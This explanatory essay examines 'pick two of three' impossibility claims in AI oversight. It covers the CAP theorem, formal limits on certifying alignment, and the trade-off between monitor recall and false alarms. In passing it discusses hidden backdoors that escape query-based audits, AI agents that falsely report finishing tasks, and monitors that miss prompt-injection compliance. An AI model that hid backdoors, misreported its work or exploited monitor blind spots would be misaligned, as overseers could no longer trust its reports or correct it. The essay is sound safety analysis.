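# Impossibility triangles in AI oversight: which are proved and which depend on design

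## What makes a "pick two of three" claim a proof?

An impossibility triangle, or trilemma, is a claim that three desirable properties cannot all hold at once, though any two of them can. Research on AI safety contains many such claims about oversight, meaning the methods people use to check, explain and restrain what an AI system does. Three come up most often. The first is about monitors, which read what an AI does and raise an alarm when it looks harmful. A monitor supposedly cannot be cheap to run, catch nearly all harmful actions and raise few false alarms. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes businesses running into problems with all three. The second is that an explanation of a model's behaviour supposedly cannot be faithful to what the model computes, complete, and simple enough for a person to follow. The third is about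 guardrails, which block, rewrite or redirect a model's inputs or outputs. A guardrail supposedly cannot be robust against every attack and still fully helpful to harmless users.

Papers use the word "trilemma" for claims with very different levels of support. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026), named after a theorem about databases, conjectures that a model cannot always be correct, unbiased and decisive when a question lacks the information needed to settle it. The "Alignment Trilemma" in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is an engineering checklist, and the paper explicitly says that it is not an impossibility result.

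### Four kinds of claim

A limit is proved when it follows logically from stated assumptions about a stated class of systems. Better engineering cannot overcome it within that class. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove such a limit for a game with a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives public advice. The defender and attacker have limited computing power or information, and the AI has more. The proof shows a trade-off between helping the defender and keeping the advice public.

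A narrow proof is as mathematically valid as a broad one, but it covers only one design, and a builder can often choose another. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certain kind of guardrail must fail somewhere. The theorem covers only a single wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model receives them and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. It does not cover output filters or hard blocklists.

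A measured trade-off is a pattern in which improving one property of the tested systems has worsened another, with no proof that it must. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) proposes a "Coherence Trilemma", in which aligned systems cannot keep internal coherence, outward conformity and transparency together. The paper bases this on 1,584 simulations with three models in 16 languages and describes the result as an empirical regularity. The simulations are real evidence about those models, but they don't guarantee that later models will behave the same way. Computing requirements in particular can change quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic, an AI developer, cut the extra computation for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%.

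A budget constraint is simpler still, because it only requires someone to divide a fixed amount of a resource. *Towards Robust Distributed Systems*, a conference talk by the computer scientist Eric Brewer (2000), gives a good example. For a given machine running given software, the data read per query times the queries answered per second is constant. If a server can read 1,000 records a second, it can answer 100 queries that need ten records each, or ten queries that need 100 each. This constraint is real, but adding a second server relaxes it.

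### The CAP theorem

The same talk contained the most famous triangle in computing, and AI researchers still compare their own triangles with it. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), for instance, lists its result beside this one in a table of classical impossibility theorems. The triangle concerns distributed databases, which keep copies of the same data on several machines, or nodes, often in different cities. Brewer named three properties that people want from these databases: consistency, availability and tolerance to network partitions, which are faults that cut some nodes off from the others. The initials give the name CAP. One slide stated the claim under the word "Theorem" as "at most two of these properties for any shared-data system". There was no proof yet, and Brewer's abstract for the talk described its ideas as "not (yet) provable principles".

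The proof came in 2002 from Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Most of the work lay in the definitions:

- Consistency means that all operations fit into one order in which each seems to finish at a single instant, as if one machine handled every request in turn. A read that begins after a write has ended must therefore return the new value, unless a later write has replaced it.
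- Availability means that every request to a working node eventually gets a response. There is no deadline.
- Partition tolerance means that both guarantees must survive even if the network loses arbitrarily many messages between nodes.

The proof splits the nodes into two groups and assumes the network loses every message between them. The stored value starts as 0. A client writes 1 in the first group, and availability requires that write to finish. Another client then reads from the second group, and availability requires that read to return a value. The second group has received the same messages as if nothing had been written, so it returns 0, but consistency requires 1. Therefore no algorithm can guarantee both availability and consistency when the network can lose these messages.

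Gilbert and Lynch first proved this for networks whose nodes have no clocks. They then showed it still holds when every node has a timer and every message arrives either within a known time or not at all.

By 2012 Brewer was warning that the "two of three" wording had always misled people. The theorem rules out only the combination of perfect consistency and perfect availability during a partition, and partitions are rare. The rest of the time a database can have both. Even during a partition, designers can choose differently for different operations. For example, an online shop might accept an order at once but hold back the card payment until the connection returns. Google's global database Spanner gives up availability when a partition forces a choice, so the theorem applies to it in full. Yet by 2017 it was available more than 99.999% of the time, largely because Google runs its own private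 network with redundant links.

### Five questions to put to a triangle

The history of CAP suggests five tests for any claim of the same shape.

1. Are the properties defined, and are they all-or-nothing or a matter of degree? Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, found that people were using one name for two different claims. Brewer treated availability as a percentage. Gilbert and Lynch, in order to prove anything, treated it as a yes-or-no property of an algorithm, and by that standard many databases with excellent uptime count as unavailable. Kleppmann's verdict was that the informal version is at best a rule of thumb, while the proved version does not match what engineers mean. Some AI papers are careful here. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), about AI agents, limits its impossibility to the exact maximum of each property.

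2. Which class of systems does the claim cover? CAP covers every algorithm for reading and writing a shared value over a network that can lose messages, which is why nobody has engineered around it. A proof about one component of a larger system has much less reach. What matters is whether the designs outside the class are ones that people can build and would want.

3. Can each pair really be had? If two of the properties already conflict, the third adds nothing and the triangle is really a dilemma. A pair may also be available only in a useless form. Gilbert and Lynch point out that a database which ignores all requests is consistent and partition-tolerant, and that one which always returns the initial value is available and partition-tolerant. They then give respectable versions of both: a single central node that holds the data, which stops answering when messages are lost, and a web cache,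 which answers quickly with pages that may be out of date. The remaining pair, consistency with availability, requires a network without partitions. As Kleppmann notes, that is an assumption about the network and not a feature of the algorithm, so the three corners of CAP were never choices of the same sort.

4. Are the assumptions consistent with each other, and true of deployed systems? If they contradict each other, no system satisfies them all, and the theorem is correct but empty. If they are merely unrealistic, it may be correct and beside the point. Kleppmann found a problem of this second sort in CAP. Because availability carries no deadline, a database could simply wait for a partition to end and then answer correctly, so the proof works only if partitions may last forever. Real ones last seconds or hours. Add a deadline for answers and the conflict comes back, this time for a reason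 that any engineer would recognise.

5. How much is lost if one property gives way slightly? Gilbert and Lynch show that with timers a database can return correct data whenever all messages arrive, and stale data only when some are lost. (Without clocks even this is impossible, since a node has no way to tell a lost message from a slow one.) Kleppmann goes further and collects results that put a price on each level of consistency. Under the strictest level, reads and writes must take time in proportion to the delay on the network. Under a weaker one called causal consistency, which keeps causes before their effects, neither has to wait for the network at all.

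The fifth question often matters most to a builder. If a triangle still holds when one property falls from 100% to 99.9%, it reflects a limit of the systems themselves. Otherwise, the conflict comes from requiring that property to be perfect.

### Hardness, undecidability and the frontier

Many of the AI claims borrow their force from computer science, where "impossible" has more than one meaning.

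A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast, or tractable, if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube. One NP-hard problem is dividing a set of weights into two piles of equal total. Weights of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 can be divided in only 16 ways, one of which works, with 5 and 8 in one pile and 3, 4 and 6 in the other. But 60 weights can be divided in more than 500 quadrillion ways. No tractable method solves every instance of this problem unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve.

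That is a statement about the worst case. If the weights are small whole numbers, a simple table of reachable totals gives the answer quickly even for long lists, and a nearly equal split is easy to find even when the weights are large. So even with a hardness proof about AI oversight, the instances that arise in practice may be easy, or an approximate answer may be good enough.

Undecidability is stronger because it means that no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer to a question in every case, however long it runs. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any given program will ever delete a file. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes a file if the answer is "no", and stops without deleting anything if the answer is "yes". Either answer about this program would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem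 extends this result to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

The theorem still allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that accepts only programs of a restricted, simpler form.

The frontier is the set of best available combinations, where no property can improve without another getting worse. If one monitor flags 90% of harmful cases (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate), while a second has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, choosing between them is a real trade-off. A third monitor with 75% and 3% is off the frontier because the second is better on both measures. Someone who has tested only these three might well call the trade-off between the first two a law. But if a fourth design achieves 92% and 1%, both of them drop off the frontier. Measured trade-offs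 show where the frontier is today, and only a proof can establish a limit that no future design will pass.

### Where impossibility results get their force

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys the field and sorts its results into five categories by the kind of obstacle that makes something impossible. Deduction covers the limits of logical certainty, including undecidability. Induction covers the limits of learning from finite experience, including the result that every learning algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Indistinguishability arises when different causes produce the same data, as when an observer tries to work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how well that person plans. Trade-offs include Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting method has all of a short list of attractive properties. Intractability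 covers shortages of time, memory or computing power.

Only five of the 44 entries in their table carry the trade-off label, so it is worth checking whether a claim stated as a trade-off rests on some other mechanism. CAP's proof, for example, relies on indistinguishability: the cut-off nodes receive the same messages whether or not a write has taken place. Finding the mechanism usually shows what would have to change to remove the limit. For CAP, messages would have to stop being lost.

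The survey also records whether each result has a proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. They mark as unproved the claim that no explanation of certain AI decisions can be both fully accurate and comprehensible, because the argument for it treats an explanation as a mathematical proof. Another claim, that nobody can predict exactly what a superhuman AI will do, depends on a definition of superhuman intelligence that is missing from its proof. Yampolskiy's own earlier argument that humanity cannot control a superior intelligence is also weak. It relies on self-referential commands and rules out only control by literal obedience, and the same reasoning would show that people cannot control other people or themselves.

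They conclude more broadly that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. They do not specify how high a probability would be enough.

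## Can any procedure certify alignment soundly, completely and quickly?

A certificate is stronger than a good test record. Programmers trust a sorting program because someone can prove from its code that it puts every possible list in order, and no number of successful runs would show as much. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, asks whether anyone could prove in the same way that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the objectives people intended. For the sake of argument, Agarwal supposes that someone has already written down an exact definition of alignment, which nobody has. Even then, the claim goes, no verifier can have all three of these properties:

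- Soundness: the verifier never approves a misaligned system.
- Generality: the verifier approves every aligned system (this half is completeness), and its verdict covers every possible input, not just a test set.
- Tractability: the verifier finishes in polynomial time.

The March 2026 version of the paper gave three arguments, or barriers, for this trilemma. A May revision, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, keeps two of them. One rests on the computing time needed to check a neural network, and the other on how little a finite number of test inputs can show.

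The March version presents each barrier as ruling out a different property. But "soundness and generality rule out tractability" is logically equivalent to "generality and tractability rule out soundness", since both mean that no verifier has all three properties. A single valid barrier would therefore prove the trilemma, so the important difference between the barriers is which verifiers and AI systems each one covers.

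### Why neural networks are hard to check

The argument for the hardness barrier starts with ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A typical verification question is whether the network's output stays below some limit for every input in a given range. Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that this problem is NP-complete. Strictly, finding an input that breaks the limit is NP-complete, while proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete. A fast method for either would give a fast method for both. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

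*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from by encoding a logic puzzle in a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and finding values for the variables that satisfy every clause is a standard NP-hard problem. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four hidden units for each clause. Three of these units correspond to the clause's three conditions, and each adds 1/3 to the output when its condition holds. The fourth subtracts 1/3 for every true condition beyond the first. A satisfied clause therefore adds exactly 1/3, however many of its conditions hold, and a failed clause adds nothing.

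Soltanalian proves that rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so in-between values can't produce a higher output than 0s and 1s can. With 30 clauses, the output can reach 10 only if some choice of values satisfies all 30. A fast method that could always tell whether such a network's output can reach its maximum would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Soltanalian tested whether such networks depend on finely tuned weights by adding small random noise to every weight. Even with this noise, no exact verification method can be fast on average for every starting network, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly by a randomised method. But the analysis lets an adversary choose the starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to check.

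The size of the problem also matters a great deal. A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of pieces of its input space, so a checker can go through the pieces and solve an easy problem on each. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that this takes time of about

n^((ℓ−1)d)

multiplied by a polynomial, where n is the width of the network, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units (which counts as two layers), the formula gives 100², or 10,000. With 20 inputs it gives 100²⁰, which is a 1 followed by 40 zeros. Froese and colleagues also prove that no general method can do much better, given a standard assumption about how long logic puzzles take to solve. So exact checking is easy for small networks and becomes hard as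 inputs and layers multiply. Language models have very many of both.

### Rice's theorem

The limit is even stricter for systems that can run arbitrary programs, because Rice's theorem rules out any verifier that always judges correctly whether they are aligned.

1. Suppose a verifier always gives the right verdict, and suppose that a system which never answers counts as unaligned.
2. Take any program and ask whether it ever stops. No algorithm can answer this for all programs.
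3. Build a new system that, on any request, first runs that program. If the program stops, the new system goes on to behave exactly like some system already known to be aligned.
4. If the program stops, the new system is aligned. If it runs forever, the new system never answers and is unaligned.
5. The verifier's verdict therefore reveals whether the program stops, so the verifier cannot exist.

(If silence counts as aligned, the same proof works with a known misaligned system in step 3.)

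Agarwal applies Rice's theorem to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Several earlier papers show that a transformer can imitate any program if its numbers have unlimited precision or if it can write out unlimited intermediate reasoning. But deployed models use fixed-precision numbers and have a maximum output length, so every run ends and a checker could in principle try every input. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to them.

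That helps little in practice, because a model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) also cites a recent proof that verifying even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For real models, the obstacle is the amount of computation, not undecidability.

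### What a finite number of queries can show

The other barrier in the May version is limited evidence. A verifier with limited time can try only finitely many inputs. Whichever inputs it tries, an aligned system and a misaligned one could answer them all identically and differ only on others. The verifier would then have the same evidence about both systems, so it would have to give both the same verdict and be wrong about one.

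For example, suppose a classifier takes a number and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A verifier tests the inputs 0.01, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.045 and 0.055 both answer 0, 0, 1, 1, but only the first is aligned.

But a verifier that can read the threshold needs no queries, because it can simply compare that number with 0.05. The barrier therefore applies only to verifiers that cannot look inside the system, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. A time limit restricts how much a verifier can read, but it doesn't force the verifier to rely on queries. The proof about the sorting program also works by reading the code, and a page of reasoning covers infinitely many lists. The March version's own example of a sound and general verifier also covers every input,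 by going through the finitely many linear pieces of a network.

Even for a verifier restricted to queries, this example works only if someone picks the two thresholds after seeing the queries. A verifier that knew the rule would query 0.05 first. If the answer is 1, the threshold is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. If the answer is 0, the classifier is misaligned unless the threshold is exactly 0.05. If either verdict were acceptable for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.051, one query at 0.0505 would be enough to reach an acceptable verdict in every case.

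Large models are different because a model can behave well on every input except one secret phrase, and an outsider doesn't know where to look. The query barrier therefore limits auditors who can only send prompts and read replies. Access to the model's weights removes this barrier, but the auditors then have to check a large network, which is hard.

### The barrier that the revision dropped

The third barrier in the March version was about a network's internal structure. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, changes the internal activity but none of the outputs. Agarwal argued that alignment depends on internal structure, so two networks with identical outputs on every input could differ in alignment. Because a certificate is about what a system computes, a sound verifier supposedly has to treat the two networks alike and must therefore misjudge one of them.

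This contradicts another assumption of the same theorem. To use Rice's theorem, the March version assumes that alignment is a semantic property, meaning it depends only on how a system maps inputs to outputs. Two systems that give the same output for every input must then be equally aligned. No definition of alignment can meet both assumptions, so the March version's theorem applies to nothing.

The evidence in the March version does not support the disputed assumption either. In one example, researchers trained agents to play a game called CoinRun on levels where the coin always lay at the far end. The agents learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. This shows that a system can look aligned in training and fail later. But an agent that ignores a moved coin behaves differently from one that fetches it, so their outputs match only on the training levels, not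 everywhere.

The step about soundness also has a gap. Agarwal's formal definition of soundness only forbids approving a misaligned system. If two networks with identical outputs differed in alignment, a verifier that read their weights, approved the aligned one and rejected the other would be sound. The May version drops the whole argument. The trilemma doesn't depend on it, since the hardness barrier is enough for a verifier that has to handle every network.

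### When a verifier gives no answer

The hardness barrier is a claim about every possible method, so one method's failure to certify a network is weak evidence for it. Because exact checking is slow, many verification tools use approximations. One such method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take, using the ranges from one layer to calculate those for the next.

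Interval bounds are sound and very fast, but they are loose. Suppose two units both output x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval method does not track that both units depend on the same x, so it only bounds the result between −1 and 1. These errors build up as the region grows, and eventually the method cannot rule out a violation even if there is none.

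A sound verifier should withhold a certificate if the network breaks the limit anywhere in the region, because the statement to be certified is then false.

An exact check distinguishes these two cases, and it takes little compute for a small network. A single hidden layer of 32 units divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 529 pieces, and a computer can check each one almost instantly. Soltanalian found the exact maximum of networks with 32 hidden units and three inputs by examining 8,436 candidate points per network. The experiment therefore measures one loose method. It provides little evidence about whether certification is impossible, because certification is clearly possible for a network this small.

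### Systems built to be checked

The hardness proofs and Rice's theorem apply to verifiers that must handle every system in a broad class, including systems designed to be as confusing as possible. A company that wants a certificate for its own system has an easier task because it can choose what to build. Großmann, who argues that alignment in general is unsolvable, accepts that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

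Many programming languages come with a type checker, which checks before a program runs that it will never make certain errors, such as adding a number to a word. A good type checker is sound and fast, but Rice's theorem implies that it must also be incomplete. Consider a program that adds 5 to the word "apple" if 1 equals 2, and otherwise returns 7. The addition can never happen, but a typical type checker rejects the program anyway, and the programmer has to delete the pointless line. Incompleteness causes little trouble here because the person who gets the rejection can rewrite the program.

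Some network designs allow a check that is sound, complete and fast all at once. In a ReLU network with no negative weights, raising any input can only raise the output or leave it unchanged, so the output over a range of inputs is highest when every input is at its maximum. Running the network once at that point shows whether it ever exceeds a limit within the range, no matter how many inputs or layers it has. However, these networks cannot represent relationships in which raising an input lowers the output.

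Froese and colleagues give a less obvious example. One measure of how sharply a network's output can change with its input is NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks in general, but takes only polynomial time for input-convex networks, a restricted type. They suggest seeking training methods and architectures that make verification efficient. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that Rice's theorem rules out a verifier for arbitrary models, but point out that one can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. In their view, alignment should come from the architecture, which should also guarantee that the system always stops.

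A builder can also leave the AI model unrestricted and get the guarantee from a check on its actions. In shielding, a simple, easily verified monitor surrounds the model and permits only actions it can check. In proof-carrying code, the model must attach a formal proof of safety to each action, and a small program checks the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the verifier stays fast. The procedure is again incomplete, because the model cannot take a safe action if the proof is too long or too hard to find.

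All of these designs need an exact rule to check, such as "never send a payment above $500" rather than "never manipulate anyone." Certification by design is therefore most useful for narrow properties of a larger system. Nobody has yet shown that a system built from verified parts can match the abilities of a large language model, but no theorem here rules it out.

### "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further than Agarwal and gives five mathematical arguments that safe AI through machine learning is impossible. The best one is about verification. It uses a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and a system that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs, and checking that is coNP-complete.

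This is a valid worst-case result, but Yao wants it to cover practical safety standards as well, which tolerate a small share of failures. A faulty formula might be false for just one of the 2^m inputs, so the proof only works for tolerances below 2^−m. Yao claims that a tolerance of one failure in a billion falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. The arithmetic points the other way:

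| Input size (m) | Number of inputs | Does the proof cover a tolerance of one in a billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | Yes, but a computer can simply try them all |
| 29 bits | about 540 million | Yes, but a computer can still try them all |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | No, the tolerance is far too loose for the proof |

Random testing is an option for larger systems. If three billion randomly chosen test runs produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. The number of runs needed doesn't grow with the system's size or complexity.

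Yao objects that average performance is the wrong measure for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad goals will search for the rare cases where safety fails. This is a good reason to distrust random tests, but it is not a defense of the theorem, because the theorem itself measures safety by the share of inputs that go wrong.

Another of the five arguments is geometric. Yao claims that the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume among the possible settings, so training will almost never find one. In the proof, Yao starts from a safe network and shifts its weights slightly in the direction that reduces its safety margin. But a network whose margin is larger than required stays safe after any small enough change to its weights, so the safe settings around it do take up volume.

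In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. If safe policies had zero volume, as the theorem claims, we would expect none. A further theorem extends the zero-volume claim to every level of tolerance, but its proof treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true. If the theorem were true, it would also hold for a tolerance of 100%, which every system meets, so the set of all systems would have zero volume.

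The paper also describes a hidden backdoor that supposedly makes any aligned system exponentially hard to verify. But the backdoor causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it with 99.9% probability.

Only the worst-case hardness of exact verification still holds, and that was already known. Yao ends with three options for developers: keep systems simple enough to verify, accept risks that nobody can rule out, or invent systems that are safe by construction. The first and third amount to building systems so that they can be verified.

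### A trilemma for finite systems

Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because they are finite. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to show that even for finite systems, no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. This trilemma has two parts, one about all finite systems together and one about a single system.

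The part about all finite systems uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. If a program stops, a finite table can record its whole run, with one row for the contents of memory at each step. For any program, one can write a logical statement that some finite table satisfies exactly when the program stops. A method for deciding which statements hold in every finite structure would therefore also decide which programs stop, and no method can do that. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations.

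That is correct, but few people need a certificate that covers machines of every finite size. A company that runs one system on known hardware needs an answer for that system, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can decide any single finite case.

Gumbau Mezquita claims that verifying a single case is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as hard as NP-hard and probably harder. This depends on how complicated the safety rule is. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that rules for a self-improving AI require a very expressive logical language, in which some rules are extremely hard to check, but argues for this assumption only informally. The paper also describes a less expressive language in which every rule takes only polynomial time to check on a given structure. Whoever writes the safety rule can choose this simpler language, but it can't express some rules.

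Gumbau Mezquita directs part of this argument at Melo and colleagues, arguing that restricting AI to finite systems that always stop only moves the difficulty elsewhere. This is a fair reply to exhaustive checking, but it misses Melo and colleagues' proposal to assemble systems from proven operations. The proof then comes with the system, so nobody has to search for it afterwards.

The second half of the paper is about AI systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can predict for every system whether its next change will preserve safety. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to changes in programs. Gumbau Mezquita then draws the much stronger conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

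This does not follow, because a problem that no algorithm can solve for every system may still be easy for a particular one. Suppose a controller is safe if its output never exceeds 100, and it rewrites itself every day so that its output rises by one, returning to 0 after 99. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet one line of arithmetic proves that it will always be safe. A more useful system could likewise keep learning while a fixed, verified component limits what it can do.

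If a system can rewrite any part of itself, including that component, its operators can still stop it after each change and certify the new version before it runs again. Gumbau Mezquita considers this a workable form of containment. The system is out of service during each check, which could take a very long time in the worst case.

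## Can a monitor be cheap, catch nearly everything and raise few false alarms?

The monitoring triangle combines the claim that a monitor which catches more harm must raise more false alarms with the claim that better detection takes more computing power. The first is provably true of a monitor that already makes the best possible use of a fixed body of evidence. No comparable theorem links recall or false alarms to computing power, and developers have already built monitors that use less computing power and are harder to get past than the ones they replaced.

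### Recall against false alarms

Most monitors score each action and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the operator sets. Lowering the threshold catches a larger share of the harmful actions (the recall) but also flags a larger share of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that scores at random and 1 for a perfect monitor.

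The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which two statisticians proved in 1933, identifies the best curve that any monitor could achieve with given evidence. For each thing the monitor might see, divide how often it appears in harmful cases by how often it appears in harmless ones. The highest possible recall for any false-positive rate comes from flagging the cases with the highest ratios first. Suppose a monitor can see only what an agent does with a file of passwords:

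| What the monitor sees | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the file to an outside address | 60% | 0.1% | 600 |
| The agent opens the file but sends nothing | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| Neither | 10% | 97.9% | 0.1 |

Flagging only the first row gives 60% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Flagging the second row as well raises recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 2.1%. To catch the last 10% of harmful cases, the monitor would have to flag everything. Any other rule would raise some of its false alarms on evidence with a lower ratio, so it would catch fewer harmful cases for the same number of false alarms.

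A more powerful model can't do better than this curve with the same evidence, but a monitor with more evidence can. For example, if the monitor could also see whether the user had asked the agent to open the file, it could split the second row into suspicious and innocent cases.

Real monitors don't have the exact ratios, so they fall short of the best curve and often have room to reduce both misses and false alarms at once. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared many language models as monitors and found that those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. But many of the models were worse than some other model on both measures. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as a judge did best of the monitors tested on recall, false alarms and early intervention, although the paper describes a "fundamental three-way trade-off" between them.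 The judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, compared with 86% and 78% for a monitor based on fixed patterns.

### Why rare harm makes false alarms expensive

The practical effect of a 5.6% false-positive rate depends on how common harmful actions are. The table assumes that a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and that the monitor has 95% recall. It also assumes that a person spends five minutes on each alarm and works eight hours a day.

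| False-positive rate | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | about 105 |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% | 2 |

A monitor's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. *StepShield* calculates a precision of about 60% for its best monitor, on a test set where 8.1% of the runs were rogue. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue, about one in 590 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

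Five minutes per alarm may be optimistic. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to check new clients. When the monitor flags a possible violation, the reviewer must decide whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory, which takes expertise in banking rules. They also point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% of analysts in security operations centres experience burnout, and teams routinely miss real threats among the false alarms. So too many false alarms can also reduce the recall of the whole system, including its human reviewers.

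If reviewers can check only a fixed number of cases, a monitor's usefulness depends on which cases it ranks highest. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. By reviewing 10% of all runs, reviewers would find 72% of these false successes using a detector based on the structure of the run, but only 13% using the best language-model judge. Picking runs at random would find about 10%. The judges gave higher scores to runs in which the agent said it had finished, whether or not it had. Half of the runs flagged by the structure-based detector were false alarms.

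### How many false alarms are affordable?

An alarm is worth acting on if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of the false alarms that come with it. The break-even point is:

affordable false-positive rate = (harmful cases ÷ harmless cases) × recall × (saving per catch ÷ cost per false alarm)

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derived a detailed version of this formula for simulated robot arms. Their monitors watch for attempts that are going to fail, so that the robot can stop, reset and start again. One robot controller failed in about 137 of every 1,000 attempts, and one monitor caught 121 of those failures. But the alarm came at step 133 on average, and the attempts would have timed out at step 220, so each catch saved an average of only 87 steps. By the study's weighting of steps against resets, 87 steps are worth 0.09 of a reset, so all 121 catches together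 saved the equivalent of about 11 resets.

Each false alarm set the robot back by the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because it had to start over on a task it was about to complete. The monitor could therefore raise only about nine false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, a rate of 1%, before they outweighed its benefit. It raised about 63, or 7.25%. On a second controller, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even for a detector that spotted every failure at the first step, the limit would be only 2% to 3.3%.

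These numbers are so strict because all 262 failures in this study were timeouts, which wasted time but broke nothing. When the robot responded to an alarm with a scripted recovery move instead of a full reset, the monitors' net time loss fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, although none of them clearly saved time overall on the two main controllers.

The same formula can justify many more false alarms for an AI agent that can do real damage. In the million-action example, suppose each false alarm costs $10 of a reviewer's time. A 1% false-positive rate is worth paying for if each catch prevents more than about $1,050 of damage, and a 0.01% rate if each catch prevents more than about $11. This supports Srikumar and Nguyen's advice that companies should match monitoring to risk, watching an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications much more closely than one that summarises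 meeting notes.

### Keeping to an alarm budget

Once an operator knows what false-positive rate is tolerable, someone has to set a threshold that achieves it. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a threshold at that rate will catch many harmful cases. For example, a monitor might score 10% of harmless cases above all harmful cases and the other 90% below all harmful cases. Its AUC would be 0.9, but it would catch no harmful cases at any false-positive rate under 10%.

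Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found something close to this with activation probes. A probe computes a score by taking a weighted sum, with learned weights, of the numbers a neural network produces internally as it processes text. Gao tested how well probes predict whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction planted in the data it reads (a prompt injection), using a set of simulated tasks called AgentDojo. One probe had an AUC of 0.92, but when its threshold was set to allow a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts.

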